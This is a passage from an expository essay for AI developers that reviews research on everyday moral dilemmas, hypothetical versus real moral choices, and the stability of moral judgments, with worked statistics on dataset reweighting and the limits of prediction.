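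Neither study shows in much detail what people's moral problems are about. The best source on that so far is *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. AI developers have also taken training data from Reddit.

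Yudkin and colleagues built their list of situations from the posts rather than from a theory. Three of them read about 400 posts, drafted headings, and revised them as they read more. They ended with 29 types, and a post could belong to several. Then 1,227 participants labelled 5,090 posts, and a language model trained on their labels sorted the rest.

The most common type, in 44.2 percent of posts, was relational transgression, or doing something that the other person in a relationship disapproves of. Relational omission, or failing to do what that person wants or expects, appeared in 24.0 percent. One example is someone who took other people's clothes out of the washing machine and didn't hang them up. More than 80 percent of the posts mentioned an identifiable relationship, most often with a friend, a mother or a boyfriend. Private emotions that might be inappropriate appeared in 12.7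 percent of posts. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, who never shows her hostility, would belong in this category.

Reddit's users are younger than the general population, so Yudkin and colleagues also asked 510 people, selected to resemble the US population, to describe an experience that had made them worry they were in the wrong. The types common on Reddit were mostly common in this survey too, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 29 types. Unlike on Reddit, though, unintended harm was the most common type, and some shares differed a lot. Privacy violations appeared in 2.3 percent of Reddit posts but in more than 10 percent of the survey stories. Some of that gap may come from the labelling, since people labelled all the survey stories and the model labelled nearly all the posts.

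### Why the figures differ

The studies counted different things. Hofmann and colleagues' 28.9 percent is a share of reports about the past hour, and the 4.7 percent from Atari and colleagues is a share of brief recordings. If someone made exactly one short moral remark every hour, a question about the past hour would catch it every time, but a half-minute recording at a random moment would catch it only about once in 120 tries. The two figures could therefore differ widely even if both methods worked perfectly. Every Reddit post behind the 44.2 percent is already about a moral doubt, so that figure can't be used to estimate how often such doubts arise.

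Hofmann and colleagues also counted acts, including ones nobody mentioned aloud, whereas the recordings captured only talk. Hofmann's participants decided for themselves what was moral, while the assistants who read the transcripts followed a coding guide. The guide was broad in some ways, and the researchers' examples of moral talk include telling someone "I love you" and calling something disgusting. But an assistant who reads "I'll drive you on Thursday" can't tell that the speaker is keeping a promise to an alcoholic brother.

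Part of the gap is probably exaggeration, as Atari and colleagues suspect. Their comparison of estimated and recorded talk is stronger evidence of this than the comparison with Hofmann and colleagues' figure, because both numbers concern conversation. People estimate how often something happens by searching for examples, and a few vivid ones can make it seem frequent. They may also count things they only wanted to say, or want to appear morally serious. Repeated prompts about morality could have similar effects and lead participants to classify an ordinary kindness as a moral event. But the comparison of estimated and recorded talk is also imperfect, because the estimates and recordings came from different people, and a long conversation can touch on morality once while most snippets of it contain nothing moral.

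Atari and colleagues don't treat the figure from the recordings as the true one. They point out that people think about things they never mention, and that the two methods may measure different parts of moral life. The disagreement matters less for a coverage check, because the builder needs to know how moral situations divide into kinds, not what share of life they take up. The studies agree on some of that division. Care was the most common concern in the phone reports, the estimates and the recordings, though fairness came first on Facebook.

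The forum also has gaps. Its users post when they are unsure, so it contains few acts that are obviously wrong and few that nobody would question. For example, a man won't write about visiting his mother every Sunday if he never wonders whether he should. Yudkin and colleagues warn that their findings don't cover severe violations and may not hold outside countries like the United States. They also kept only posts with at least five comments giving a verdict, which leaves out problems that other users found dull.

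All of these methods miss situations that people fail to notice. Someone who doesn't see that a colleague is in distress won't report it when a phone prompts her, talk about it at dinner or ask strangers online whether she was wrong.

### Correcting the mix

When a dataset has too few cases of one type, a builder can give those cases more weight. The standard weight is the share that type should have divided by the share it does have.

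For example, a builder might have a dataset of 1,000 items, 50 of which concern failures toward a friend or relative, and use the Reddit figure for relational omission, 24 percent, as the target share. This treats each item as belonging to only one type, so the shares add up to 100 percent.

| Kind of situation | Items | Share in the data | Target share | Weight per item | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
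| Failures toward a friend or relative | 50 | 5% | 24% | 0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8 | 240 |
| Everything else | 950 | 95% | 76% | 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8 | 760 |

The mix is now right, but the dataset has become less informative. Each of the 50 items counts six times as much as any other, so one badly worded story or careless answer among them does six times the damage. Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

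effective size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 × 4.8² + 950 × 0.8² = 1,152 + 608 = 1,760. The effective size is 1,000,000 / 1,760, or about 568, so the correction leaves the builder with the equivalent of 432 fewer items.

Collecting more cases would be better. If the builder adds 250 new items about letting down friends and relatives, the dataset will have 300 such items out of 1,250, or 24 percent. Every item can then count equally, and none has to be discarded.

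The 24 percent target is also less certain than it looks. Participants who labelled the Reddit posts gave each one 2.76 types on average, so the 24 percent overlaps with the shares of other types. A builder who keeps these overlaps has to adjust all the types together. Another source could also give a different target. If it were 12 percent, the weight on the 50 items would be 2.4 and the effective size about 906. It makes sense to try several plausible targets and see whether the conclusions change.

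Weighting also assumes that the items of a type represent that type. If all 50 are about forgotten birthdays, the correction makes birthdays count for nearly a quarter of the dataset and adds nothing about hospital visits or unpaid loans. Reddit commenters condemned the poster for relational omissions 23.6 percent of the time, less often than for any other type and below the average of 31 percent. If the 50 stories describe unusually bad behaviour, extra weight will make people look harsher about such failures than they are.

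If the dataset has no items of a type, weighting can't help, because the rule would divide 24 percent by zero and there are no answers to multiply. A model may still produce verdicts on such cases, but they will be extrapolated from other kinds of cases. The kidney study that left dependents out of its pairs had this problem, and the only remedy was to ask people about dependents.

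## Comparing people's answers with what they do

A dataset can cover the right mix of situations and still be little help in predicting how the respondents behave. Someone could sensibly judge fifty stories about hospital visits and never visit anyone. To test predictive validity, psychologists ask people to judge hypothetical cases and, a week or more later, give them a real choice with the same structure.

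The same people have to answer the questions and face the real choice, because otherwise researchers can compare only group averages. There has to be a wait between the two, or participants may remember what they said and act to match it. The questions and the choice also have to be about the same kind of act. If the questions were about killing and the real choice is about returning a lost wallet, a poor match may only mean that people treat killing and wallets differently. Finally, participants have to believe that something will really happen to somebody. No ethics board would let researchers stage a real trolley dilemma, so the experiments use small electric shocks, meals and money.

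### Group averages and individual forecasts

Researchers can ask whether people on average behave differently from how they answer, and whether a person's answer helps predict what that person does. A result on one question doesn't settle the other.

Suppose 100 people say how much of £20 they would give up to spare a stranger some pain, and each later gives up exactly £5 less than they said. The average answer is £5 too high, but a researcher who knows to subtract £5 can predict exactly what each person gives up. In another group of 100, 50 people say they would redirect a shock and 50 people do, but only 25 of those who do had said they would. The average answer is exactly right, but knowing a person's answer doesn't help a researcher predict whether that person redirects the shock.

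A hospital can use survey answers to estimate how many people in a town will sign a donor card if the answers are accurate on average, even if they are wrong about some individuals. But predicting what a particular kidney volunteer will do requires her answers to be a reliable guide to her own actions.

### How averages shift when the stakes are real

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and 20 chances to spend it. On each trial, the participant could pay up to £1 to weaken a painful shock that another volunteer was due to receive, and the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a button randomly multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so participants could make as much as £200. They had met the other volunteer and felt a mild sample shock, and they watched what they believed was live video of the volunteer's hand.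 The volunteer was actually working with the researchers, and the video was a recording of earlier shocks.

These participants kept £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the task and said what they would do, kept an imaginary £1.53. People don't seem to expect this difference. Of 88 others who heard about the experiment, 74 percent predicted that participants would inflict less harm when the shocks were real.

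Some of this large gap probably comes from how the researchers put the question rather than from hypocrisy. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. They said they would keep £1.53 on average, with a standard deviation of £5.43, which is almost exactly what would result if two people kept everything and 24 kept nothing. So the readers seem to have made one all-or-nothing choice, while participants in the real task made twenty small ones and could let a weak shock through to save 40p.

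FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version closer to the real task in steps, with new participants each time. One group read a longer description. Another worked through all twenty trials on a computer, knowing that nothing was at stake. A third group also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, so only the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept significantly more money at each step, and the third group kept about as much as the people in the real task. That comparison is between only 15 people and 20, but it suggests that the short description failed to predict real behavior mainly because it left so much out. Since nobody did both tasks, the comparison doesn't show whether the people who kept most in imagination would also have kept most in reality.

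Real stakes can push choices in different directions. In an experiment structured like a trolley problem, participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal instead of five others. When the choice was imaginary, 91 percent of British participants and 73 percent of Chinese participants said they would click. When the meals were real, 80 percent and 49 percent clicked.

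*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) found the opposite shift. Students at Ghent University came into a laboratory one at a time and saw a shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that after 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered any shocks. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16 percent did nothing. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34 percent of them said they would do nothing.

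One suggested explanation for the results of the mouse experiment and the Cambridge money experiment is that people fail to foresee, while calm, how emotion will change what they want. This doesn't obviously explain the results of the orphanage meals experiment. In the mouse experiment, the animals were in the room with the participants. The Ghent researchers pointed out that the outcome of the orphanage experiment came weeks later on another continent, and that the experiment took away a benefit it had itself provided, so the children gained meals whatever anyone clicked.

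Whatever the explanation, a builder can't correct all hypothetical answers by the same amount. In the mouse experiment, the share who acted was 18 points higher than the share who said they would. Adding 18 points to the Chinese participants' answers about the meals would give a forecast of 91 percent, but 49 percent clicked.

### Forecasting who will press the button

Bostyn and colleagues ran the mouse experiment mainly to test whether students who approved more of sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas were more likely to press the button. One to two weeks before facing the real mice, the students had read ten trolley-type dilemmas online and rated how appropriate each sacrifice would be on a five-point scale.

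An odds ratio of 1 means there is no link, and a higher value means that students who approved more of sacrifices were more likely to press. Among students who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance (p = .406). Among those who only imagined the mice, it was 2.14 (p = .030). Measures of empathy, psychopathic traits and enjoyment of hard thinking didn't predict the real choice either, although several were related to the ratings on paper.

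The ratings did predict other things about the real choice. Among the students who pressed the button, those who had approved more of sacrifices pressed sooner. Across the whole group, students who had approved more also had less doubt about their decision and felt less discomfort in making it. This matters if the aim is to learn what someone is committed to, because a student who disapproved of sacrifices in her ratings, then pressed the button and felt terrible about it, may still hold the value behind her answers.

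### The 2019 exchange

In 2019, the journal that published the mouse experiment ran four commentaries on it and a reply from the Ghent team. One commentary defended hypothetical dilemmas as evidence of how people judge each other, whether or not people's answers to them predict behavior. The other three questioned what the experiment had shown.

Evans and Brandt (2019) noticed that the original study hadn't tested whether ratings on paper predict imagined choices better than real ones. That test is needed because a link can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even though the two links don't differ significantly. When they ran it on the original data, the difference was not significant (p = .32). But the test had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so this result isn't very informative.

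The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio with real mice, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.7 to about 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and 2.14, the odds ratio for the imagined mice.

The Ghent team accepted that they had missed an opportunity by not planning for this test, but warned against concluding much from it. They argued that the size of their real-mouse group gave them a 97 percent chance of detecting a link as strong as the one for imagined mice. The wide confidence interval makes that figure look optimistic. Both sides also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how far the data should shift someone's belief from one hypothesis towards another. Evans and Brandt found moderate support for no difference between real and imagined mice. The Ghent team used a different comparison and found that a difference in the expected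 direction was about 1.5 times as credible as none. They added that neither calculation was strong enough to settle the issue, which seems right.

Two defenders of trolley research objected to how the team had used the ratings. The students had rated the sacrifice in each dilemma and, separately, the option of refusing to make it. In most trolley research, people compare the two options in a single rating. The critics therefore subtracted each student's rating of refusal from their rating of the sacrifice. The odds ratio for the real mice rose to about 1.6, with a p-value of .077, or .063 after adjusting for age and gender. Both p-values are slightly above the usual threshold of .05, but would fall below it in a test that counted only the expected direction.

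The team replied that the two ratings measure independent tendencies and vary by different amounts, and that subtracting one from the other gives the same score to someone who rated both options high and someone who rated both low. Giving these two people the same score would be a serious problem when measuring their moral outlook, but it matters less when predicting which option they will take, because both are hard to predict. A better reason for caution is that the critics chose their score after the data had been collected. Their reanalysis makes it hard to claim that the experiment showed there was no link, but it doesn't establish that there was one.

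The same critics argued that predicting what individuals will do was never the main strength of trolley dilemmas. Psychologists compare the switch and footbridge cases to learn which mental processes everyone shares, and a dilemma could help with this even if all respondents gave the same answer. The critics likened faulting the dilemmas for poor prediction to faulting a visual illusion for not measuring how well people see. They may well be right about psychology, but anyone who fits weights to one respondent's verdicts relies on the differences between people that these critics consider secondary.

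The researchers who ran the orphanage experiment wrote the last commentary. They observed that the Ghent students had judged whether sacrifices were appropriate in other dilemmas, and had then either pressed a button or said whether they would press it. No student had said whether pressing it would be right, so the Ghent experiment couldn't show whether people do what they judge to be right in the situation they face.

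These critics had collected both judgments and acts in another version of their own experiment. Some participants could save five children's meals by clicking a switch, and others could do so by dragging a photograph of a single child into the path of the threat. As in the usual switch and footbridge cases, more people judged clicking permissible than dragging, but the shares who actually clicked and dragged did not differ significantly. A difference that is clear in people's judgments may therefore be small or absent in their behavior. Participants' judgments of what was right were still related to what they did, so judgments may help predict who will act.

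The critics also disliked the deception. They wondered whether it had fooled the Ghent students, since many people have heard of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger dangerous shocks. When the team asked the students, only 12 said they had been certain that no shock would come, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. But the students' average certainty that no shock would come was 55 percent, so many of them may have made their choice thinking that a shock was possible but probably wouldn't happen.

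### Stronger tests with people and money

The Ghent researchers later ran a version with human victims and real shocks. An early report, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, covered 438 participants, and the later *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* covers 794 across two studies. Participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas. Two weeks later they came to the laboratory and found three people sitting with electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would get a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Bostyn writes in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that for some participants, redirecting the shock meant walking up to the third person, looking them in the eyes and pressing a button on their shoulder.

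This time people's answers predicted their choices. The researchers call the prediction moderate in the paper, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in the essay. By either description, most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained. Whether people had to act up close or from a distance made no significant difference to what they did. That is a little surprising, since the switch and footbridge cases differ partly in this respect and get very different answers as written dilemmas.

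In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) tested forecasts over a much longer interval. The 301 online participants had answered six hypothetical life-and-death trolley cases four to five years earlier. In the new task, the tracks held bags of money, and each bag was another participant's $1 bonus. The person choosing kept their own bonus whatever they did. The 15 cases had zero, one, three or five bags on each track, and one case, picked at random, counted for real.

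Dickinson tested whether people who had shown any of several patterns in their earlier answers were more likely to show the same pattern in their choices. The figures below adjust for age, sex, sleepiness, concern for others and scores on a test of careful thinking. The p-values are one-sided, in the direction Dickinson had predicted in advance.

| Pattern in the new choices | Increase in probability if earlier answers showed it | p (one direction) |
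|---|---|---|
| Always chose the smaller loss | 13 points | .003 |
| Always chose the smaller loss when both tracks held bags | 7 points | .058 |
| At least once let the larger loss happen by doing nothing | 18 points | .035 |
| At least once pulled the lever when this saved no bonuses overall | 13 points | .072 |
| At least once pulled the lever when this increased the loss | 5 points | Not significant |

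Finding some link after four or five years is impressive. But the result in the second row, which is the closest to an ordinary trolley problem, is weaker than the result in the first. There was also little variation for the earlier answers to predict, because about 87 percent of participants always chose the smaller loss in those cases. The 18-point figure in the third row is the largest, but only about 14 people showed that pattern.

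The first row includes cases where one track was empty, so choosing it cost nobody a bonus. Someone who destroyed five bonuses when an empty track was available may not have been paying attention. Scores on the test of careful thinking, which uses questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, predicted choices in the new task more consistently than any other personal characteristic measured. People's choices may therefore have been consistent across the two tasks partly because some people read the questions more carefully than others. Dickinson adjusted for scores on the test, but six questions are unlikely to fully measure how carefully someone reads. The stakes were also very low, at a dollar of somebody else's money.

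### Reasons that the hypothetical cases left out

In the shock experiment, participants watched the shocks and then had to choose again, with the same three people in the same seats. About a third (35 percent in the early report) changed their decision. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain more evenly. One told the researchers, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before."

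Bostyn makes a stronger claim in the essay, that knowing a participant's first decision revealed nothing about the second. This doesn't follow from a third of people switching. If half the participants had redirected the shock in each round, a third switching would mean that two thirds repeated themselves, and the first choice would be a fairly good guide to the second. It would be no guide only if one option was much more popular. Suppose a share p of participants takes the more popular option in each round, and the two choices are unrelated. The share who switch is then

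2p(1 − p)

which equals one third when p is about 0.79. So the claim in the essay is compatible with the published switching rate if roughly four fifths of participants took the popular option each time. If the split was closer to even, the first choice did help to predict the second. The switching rate is the safer of the two findings to rely on.

The reasons people gave for their choices are at least as useful to someone building an AI as the rates. Some gave reasons familiar from the trolley literature, such as that one person suffering is better than two, or that they would not actively hurt anyone. Others thought being shocked alone was worse than being shocked with someone else, since the pair at least had each other. Some did not want to be responsible for picking a victim and preferred to leave it to where people had sat.

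All of these people may be living up to their principles. A participant who redirects the shock in the first round but refuses to in the second may be consistently trying to share the burden, even though her choices about sacrifice look inconsistent. If a researcher fitted weights to her choices using only the number of people harmed, the model would treat her second choice as noise. A standard dilemma has no earlier round, so it leaves out who has already suffered, much as the kidney study left out dependents.

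The steps that FeldmanHall and colleagues added to their imaginary task suggest a partial remedy, which is to give hypothetical cases the details of the real ones. People's answers may then come closer to what they do. The study's evidence concerns averages, so whether more detailed cases also improve predictions about individuals still needs to be tested.

### Many answers against many acts

A single act is a noisy measure of a person. Whether a student presses a button may depend on how she slept, or on which cage she looked at first. Noise of this kind hides links that are really there, and statisticians have a standard formula for how much:

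observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the acts)

A correlation measures how closely two things go together, from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. Reliability is the share of the differences between people that reflects something lasting about them. In the mouse experiment, the ten ratings of sacrifices together had an estimated reliability of .86. The reliability of a single button press is unknown, but if it were .25, a true correlation of .40 would show up as .40 × √(.86 × .25), or about .19. Asking the students to rate another hundred dilemmas would barely change this, because the low reliability is in the button press.

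*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes mixed evidence that people's answers to dilemmas predict their behaviour, and criticises earlier work for measuring each with a single observation. It points to research on dishonesty that used many observations of both. American online workers judged a long series of dilemmas and did a simulated coin-flip task, in which they earned money for each flip they reported having predicted correctly, so they could earn more by lying. One reported success doesn't show whether someone lied, but over many flips an honest person will be right only about half the time.

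The researchers varied each dilemma in two ways. A moral norm either forbade or required the action, and the benefits of acting were either greater or smaller than the harms. From people's answers across these versions, the researchers estimated how sensitive people were to consequences and to norms, and how reluctant they were to act at all. People who were more sensitive to norms were less dishonest. The researchers also expected sensitivity to consequences to be linked to dishonesty when lying served a greater good, but they found no such link.

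This result is more encouraging for the use of dilemmas than the mouse experiment, because the answers predicted honesty, a different kind of behaviour from that in the cases. It is less encouraging for anyone who has only ordinary trolley answers. A person may refuse to push the man off the footbridge because she takes the rule against killing seriously, or because she dislikes intervening in anything. In this research, only respect for norms predicted honesty as expected. A single "no" to one footbridge case isn't enough to tell which reason she had, so a builder who hopes to predict conduct should collect answers to several versions of a case.

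### What a weak link is worth

None of these experiments suggests that we can predict a person's actions with much accuracy from their answers to a few dilemmas. A hypothetical example shows how little a weak but real link between answers and actions can improve such predictions. Suppose 200 people say whether they would endorse a sacrifice, and all of them later face a real version of the choice.

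| Answer on paper | Made the sacrifice | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed it | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Rejected it | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 105 | 95 | 200 |

For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation is the product of the two counts where answer and act agree, minus the product of the two where they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

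(60 × 55 − 40 × 45) / √(100 × 100 × 105 × 95) = 1,500 / 9,987 ≈ 0.15

In a sample of this size, a correlation of 0.15 would just reach statistical significance, and a paper could correctly report that hypothetical answers predict behaviour. Someone who used the answers to guess what each person did would be right about the 60 endorsers who acted and the 55 rejecters who did not, or 57.5 percent of the 200 people. Someone who ignored the answers and always guessed "act" would be right about 105 people, or 52.5 percent, which is ten fewer correct guesses.

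When nearly everyone makes the same choice, people's answers may not help at all in predicting what they do. Suppose 90 of the 100 endorsers act and 78 of the 100 rejecters do. The total is 84 percent, the same as in the mouse experiment, and the correlation is slightly higher than before, at about 0.16. But the best guess for both endorsers and rejecters is "act", so the predictions are right 84 percent of the time with or without the answers.

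A weak link between people's answers and their actions is more useful for comparing groups than for predicting what individuals will do. If the rates in the first table hold elsewhere, 57 percent of residents should act in a town where 80 percent endorse the sacrifice, compared with 48 percent in a town where 20 percent endorse it. A researcher with large samples could use that difference, even though forecasts for individual residents would be barely better than guessing.

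When someone claims that a set of verdicts predicts conduct, a builder should therefore ask how many more acts it predicts correctly than always guessing the most common choice would. A correlation or a p-value is not enough. The comparison requires real choices from at least some of the people who gave the verdicts.

A system that acted on people's behalf by following their answers in the first table would do something different from what the person did in 85 of 200 cases. A language model trained on the answers could add further errors, since its answers about values may not match its choices. Some of the 85 people might be grateful to a system that held them to their answers. Others might find, as the participants in the shock experiment did, that the real situation included something that mattered to them and that nobody had asked about. The table doesn't show who is in which group, and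 a higher correlation wouldn't either. A builder would have to ask these people whether they stand by their answer or by what they did.

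## Checking whether answers hold steady across time and wording

Asking people whether they stand by an answer only makes sense if they would give the same answer next week, and a survey that asks each question once can't show whether they would. Suppose the kidney volunteer picks the patient who drinks less. The researcher records the same choice whether she has a settled view about drinking, found the two patients about equal and just picked one, or was swayed by a passing mood.

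Repeating the question helps to separate these possibilities. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) argue that if values shape people's judgments in a steady way, people should at least give the same verdict when they see the same case again. Someone who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday will probably have to explain the change, unlike someone who orders pasta one day and pizza the next. Steady answers can still come from a mental shortcut, but if a participant keeps changing her answer for no reason, AI developers shouldn't treat any single answer as a record of what she values.

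Researchers have to disguise a repeated question, or people may just remember their earlier answer. They change the characters' names, or swap the two patients' positions on the screen and shuffle the order of their features.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues invited people to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had sixty pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. For each of those six pairs, the researchers calculated every participant's response stability, the percentage of times the participant gave their more frequent answer. Someone who picked patient A eight times out of ten scored 80 percent. The score can't fall below 50 percent, and someone who chose by tossing a coin would average about 62 percent, because ten tosses usually don't split evenly. A stability of 62 percent is therefore no evidence of a preference.

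The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second. They analysed only those who answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, average stability was above 99 percent for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and between 86 and 88 percent for three contested pairs. All but 5 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs. The people who dropped out may have been less careful than those who stayed, in which case the figures for the whole group would be lower.

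In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years, had an elderly dependent and could work 20 hours a week after the transplant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no dependents and could work 40 hours. They also differed in weight. Participants chose the first patient 53 percent of the time. This split came mostly from people disagreeing with each other, since the average participant gave her usual answer 86 percent of the time.

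The best explanation the researchers found for the changed answers was that some pairs were close calls. They used the choice formula to score both patients by each participant's own weights, and on contested pairs people changed their answers more often when the two scores were close. Misclicks don't explain the changes, because when a window in the second study asked participants to confirm each choice, they went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. Neither haste nor the number of differences between the patients seems to explain them. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and one of the easy pairs differed on five features, as many as the contested pairs did.

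This makes weights harder to estimate. People answer easy pairs consistently, but those answers reveal little because many different sets of weights would predict the same choice. Close pairs show how many years of life people would trade for a dependent, but their answers to these pairs are less consistent.

### A larger study and a second measure

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with more people, eight features per patient and up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had sixty pairs, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

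The other 48 or so pairs in each session were new, so the researchers needed another way to compare a person's sessions. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers, had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs, and counted how often the predictions matched. Two unrelated models would match sometimes by luck, so the measure corrects for this:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

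Suppose the models from a volunteer's first and second sessions agree on 80 percent of pairs, and each picks the left-hand patient half the time. Chance would produce 50 percent agreement, so her model stability is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A score of 1 means the two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

A volunteer may get a low score without having changed how she decides, because sixty answers may be too few to recover her way of deciding. Boerstler and colleagues tested this in their second study with an invented participant who always followed the same rules, giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then to whoever had more dependents, and so on. Models fitted to this participant's separate sessions agreed on only 88.6 percent of pairs, compared with 79.6 percent for models fitted to real people's sessions. If real people's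 rules are about as hard to recover, more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would have appeared even if she had been perfectly consistent.

They also found that models of different people agreed on 73.4 percent of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person did. This doesn't show that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers, because the models of different people drew on all of each person's sessions, while the models compared within a person drew on one session each. Models built from so much less data were bound to disagree more.

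### Trolley cases a week apart

People's answers to moral dilemmas are similarly unsteady. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. People answered on a seven-point scale, and again six to eight days later. About half of the ratings changed, and 14 percent crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. The share of ratings that reversed ranged from 8 percent in a dilemma about organ transplants to 20 percent in one about poisonous gas.

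Some studies use a single dilemma to class people as utilitarians or deontologists. On these figures, about one person in seven would get the other label a week later. Fifty-four percent of participants reversed at least one verdict, and most of them reversed only one or two, so the problem isn't confined to a few careless people.

Replacing dilemmas with general statements may not make answers much more stable. The correlation between the two sets of dilemma ratings was 0.66. For the five scales of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which mostly measures agreement with general moral statements, one earlier study found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82, and another between 0.46 and 0.75. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas directly with two moral questionnaires and found them about equally stable.

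Luttrell and Togans (2021) followed attitudes toward 19 topics in five studies and found that people's attitudes were steadier over time when they said those attitudes had a moral basis. This held even after allowing for how certain people were and how important they thought the topic was, although the effect varied by topic. AI developers could therefore ask people how far an attitude rests on their moral convictions, which is much easier than questioning them again a month later.

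### The limit on prediction

Unsteady answers limit how well any model can predict them. Suppose a volunteer picks patient A 86 percent of the time whenever she sees a certain pair, and that her answer on one day doesn't affect her answer on another. Two of her answers will match if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.7396 + 0.0196 ≈ 0.76

If a participant gives her usual answer to a question 86 percent of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right equally often. A model that repeats one of her earlier answers will match her next one 76 percent of the time. No model can exceed 86 percent without information about the occasion, such as how tired she is.

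The 76 percent figure applies to one person, or to a group whose members are all equally consistent. If half of a group always give their usual answer and the other half give theirs 72 percent of the time, the average is still 86 percent, but two answers from the same person will match about 80 percent of the time.

The volunteer's 14 percent measures something different from the 14 percent of trolley verdicts that reversed. The volunteer departs from her usual answer 14 percent of the time, so two of her answers differ about 24 percent of the time. In the trolley study, a person's two answers fell on opposite sides 14 percent of the time. If we ignore answers at the midpoint and assume that everyone wavered equally, people would have given their usual verdict about 92 percent of the time.

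People's inconsistency limits how accurately a model can predict their answers, and a developer needs to know that limit to judge a model's score. The models in Boerstler and colleagues' second study were right about 89 percent of the time on average, while average stability on the repeated pairs was 93 percent. If the other pairs were similarly stable, better modelling could have added only about four percentage points. A developer whose model correctly predicts single answers to contested pairs 97 percent of the time should check whether the test answers were also in the training data.

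Keswani and colleagues found that models were worse at predicting the answers of people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. When each person had their own model, the error rate for these people was 16 points higher than for people who were stable on both measures. The gap was 5 points when the researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the highest accuracy a model can reach is lower for less stable people. To find out whether a system serves some people worse than others, a developer should compare its accuracy for each person with the highest accuracy possible for that person.

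Asking again can give the builder a better record of what the volunteer usually says, but it doesn't make her single answers more predictable. If she gives her usual answer 86 percent of the time and is asked three times, the majority will be her usual answer with probability 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14, or about 95 percent. A model could in principle match her usual answer every time.

### How the question changes the verdict

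Someone who gives the same answer every week may still give a different one when the question is reworded, though small changes in vocabulary don't always matter much. *Wording effects in moral judgments* compared "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" in questions about 15 stories. People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the differences were small.

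Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015) found that more people thought someone should divert the trolley than thought it permissible to divert it. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because anything a person should do must also be permissible. Some respondents may have understood "permissible" as a question about rules or the law. Anyone who merges "should" and "permissible" answers for AI training may therefore be combining answers to two different questions.

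Asking people what they would do is also different from asking them what is appropriate. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, asked 334 French psychology students how appropriate a sacrifice was and whether they would make it. Half of the students read a short story before the questions, and the others saw only the questions. In the footbridge dilemma, for instance, the questions already mentioned the stranger on the footbridge and the five workmen. The story added that pushing the stranger was the only way to save the workmen and that it would work.

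Reading the story made no difference to how appropriate students thought the sacrifice was, but it made them more willing to carry it out, by half a point on a six-point scale. About a sixth of this increase came from students finding the sacrifice a more plausible way to save the five. The students always rated appropriateness first, so their ratings may have influenced what they said they would do. Still, a builder who tested only the appropriateness question might wrongly conclude that the details didn't matter.

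Added detail sometimes changes people's answers greatly. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which full information made the odds of choosing the sacrifice nearly 20 times larger than partial information did. If one person in five chose the sacrifice with partial information, an increase of that size would raise the proportion to about five in six.

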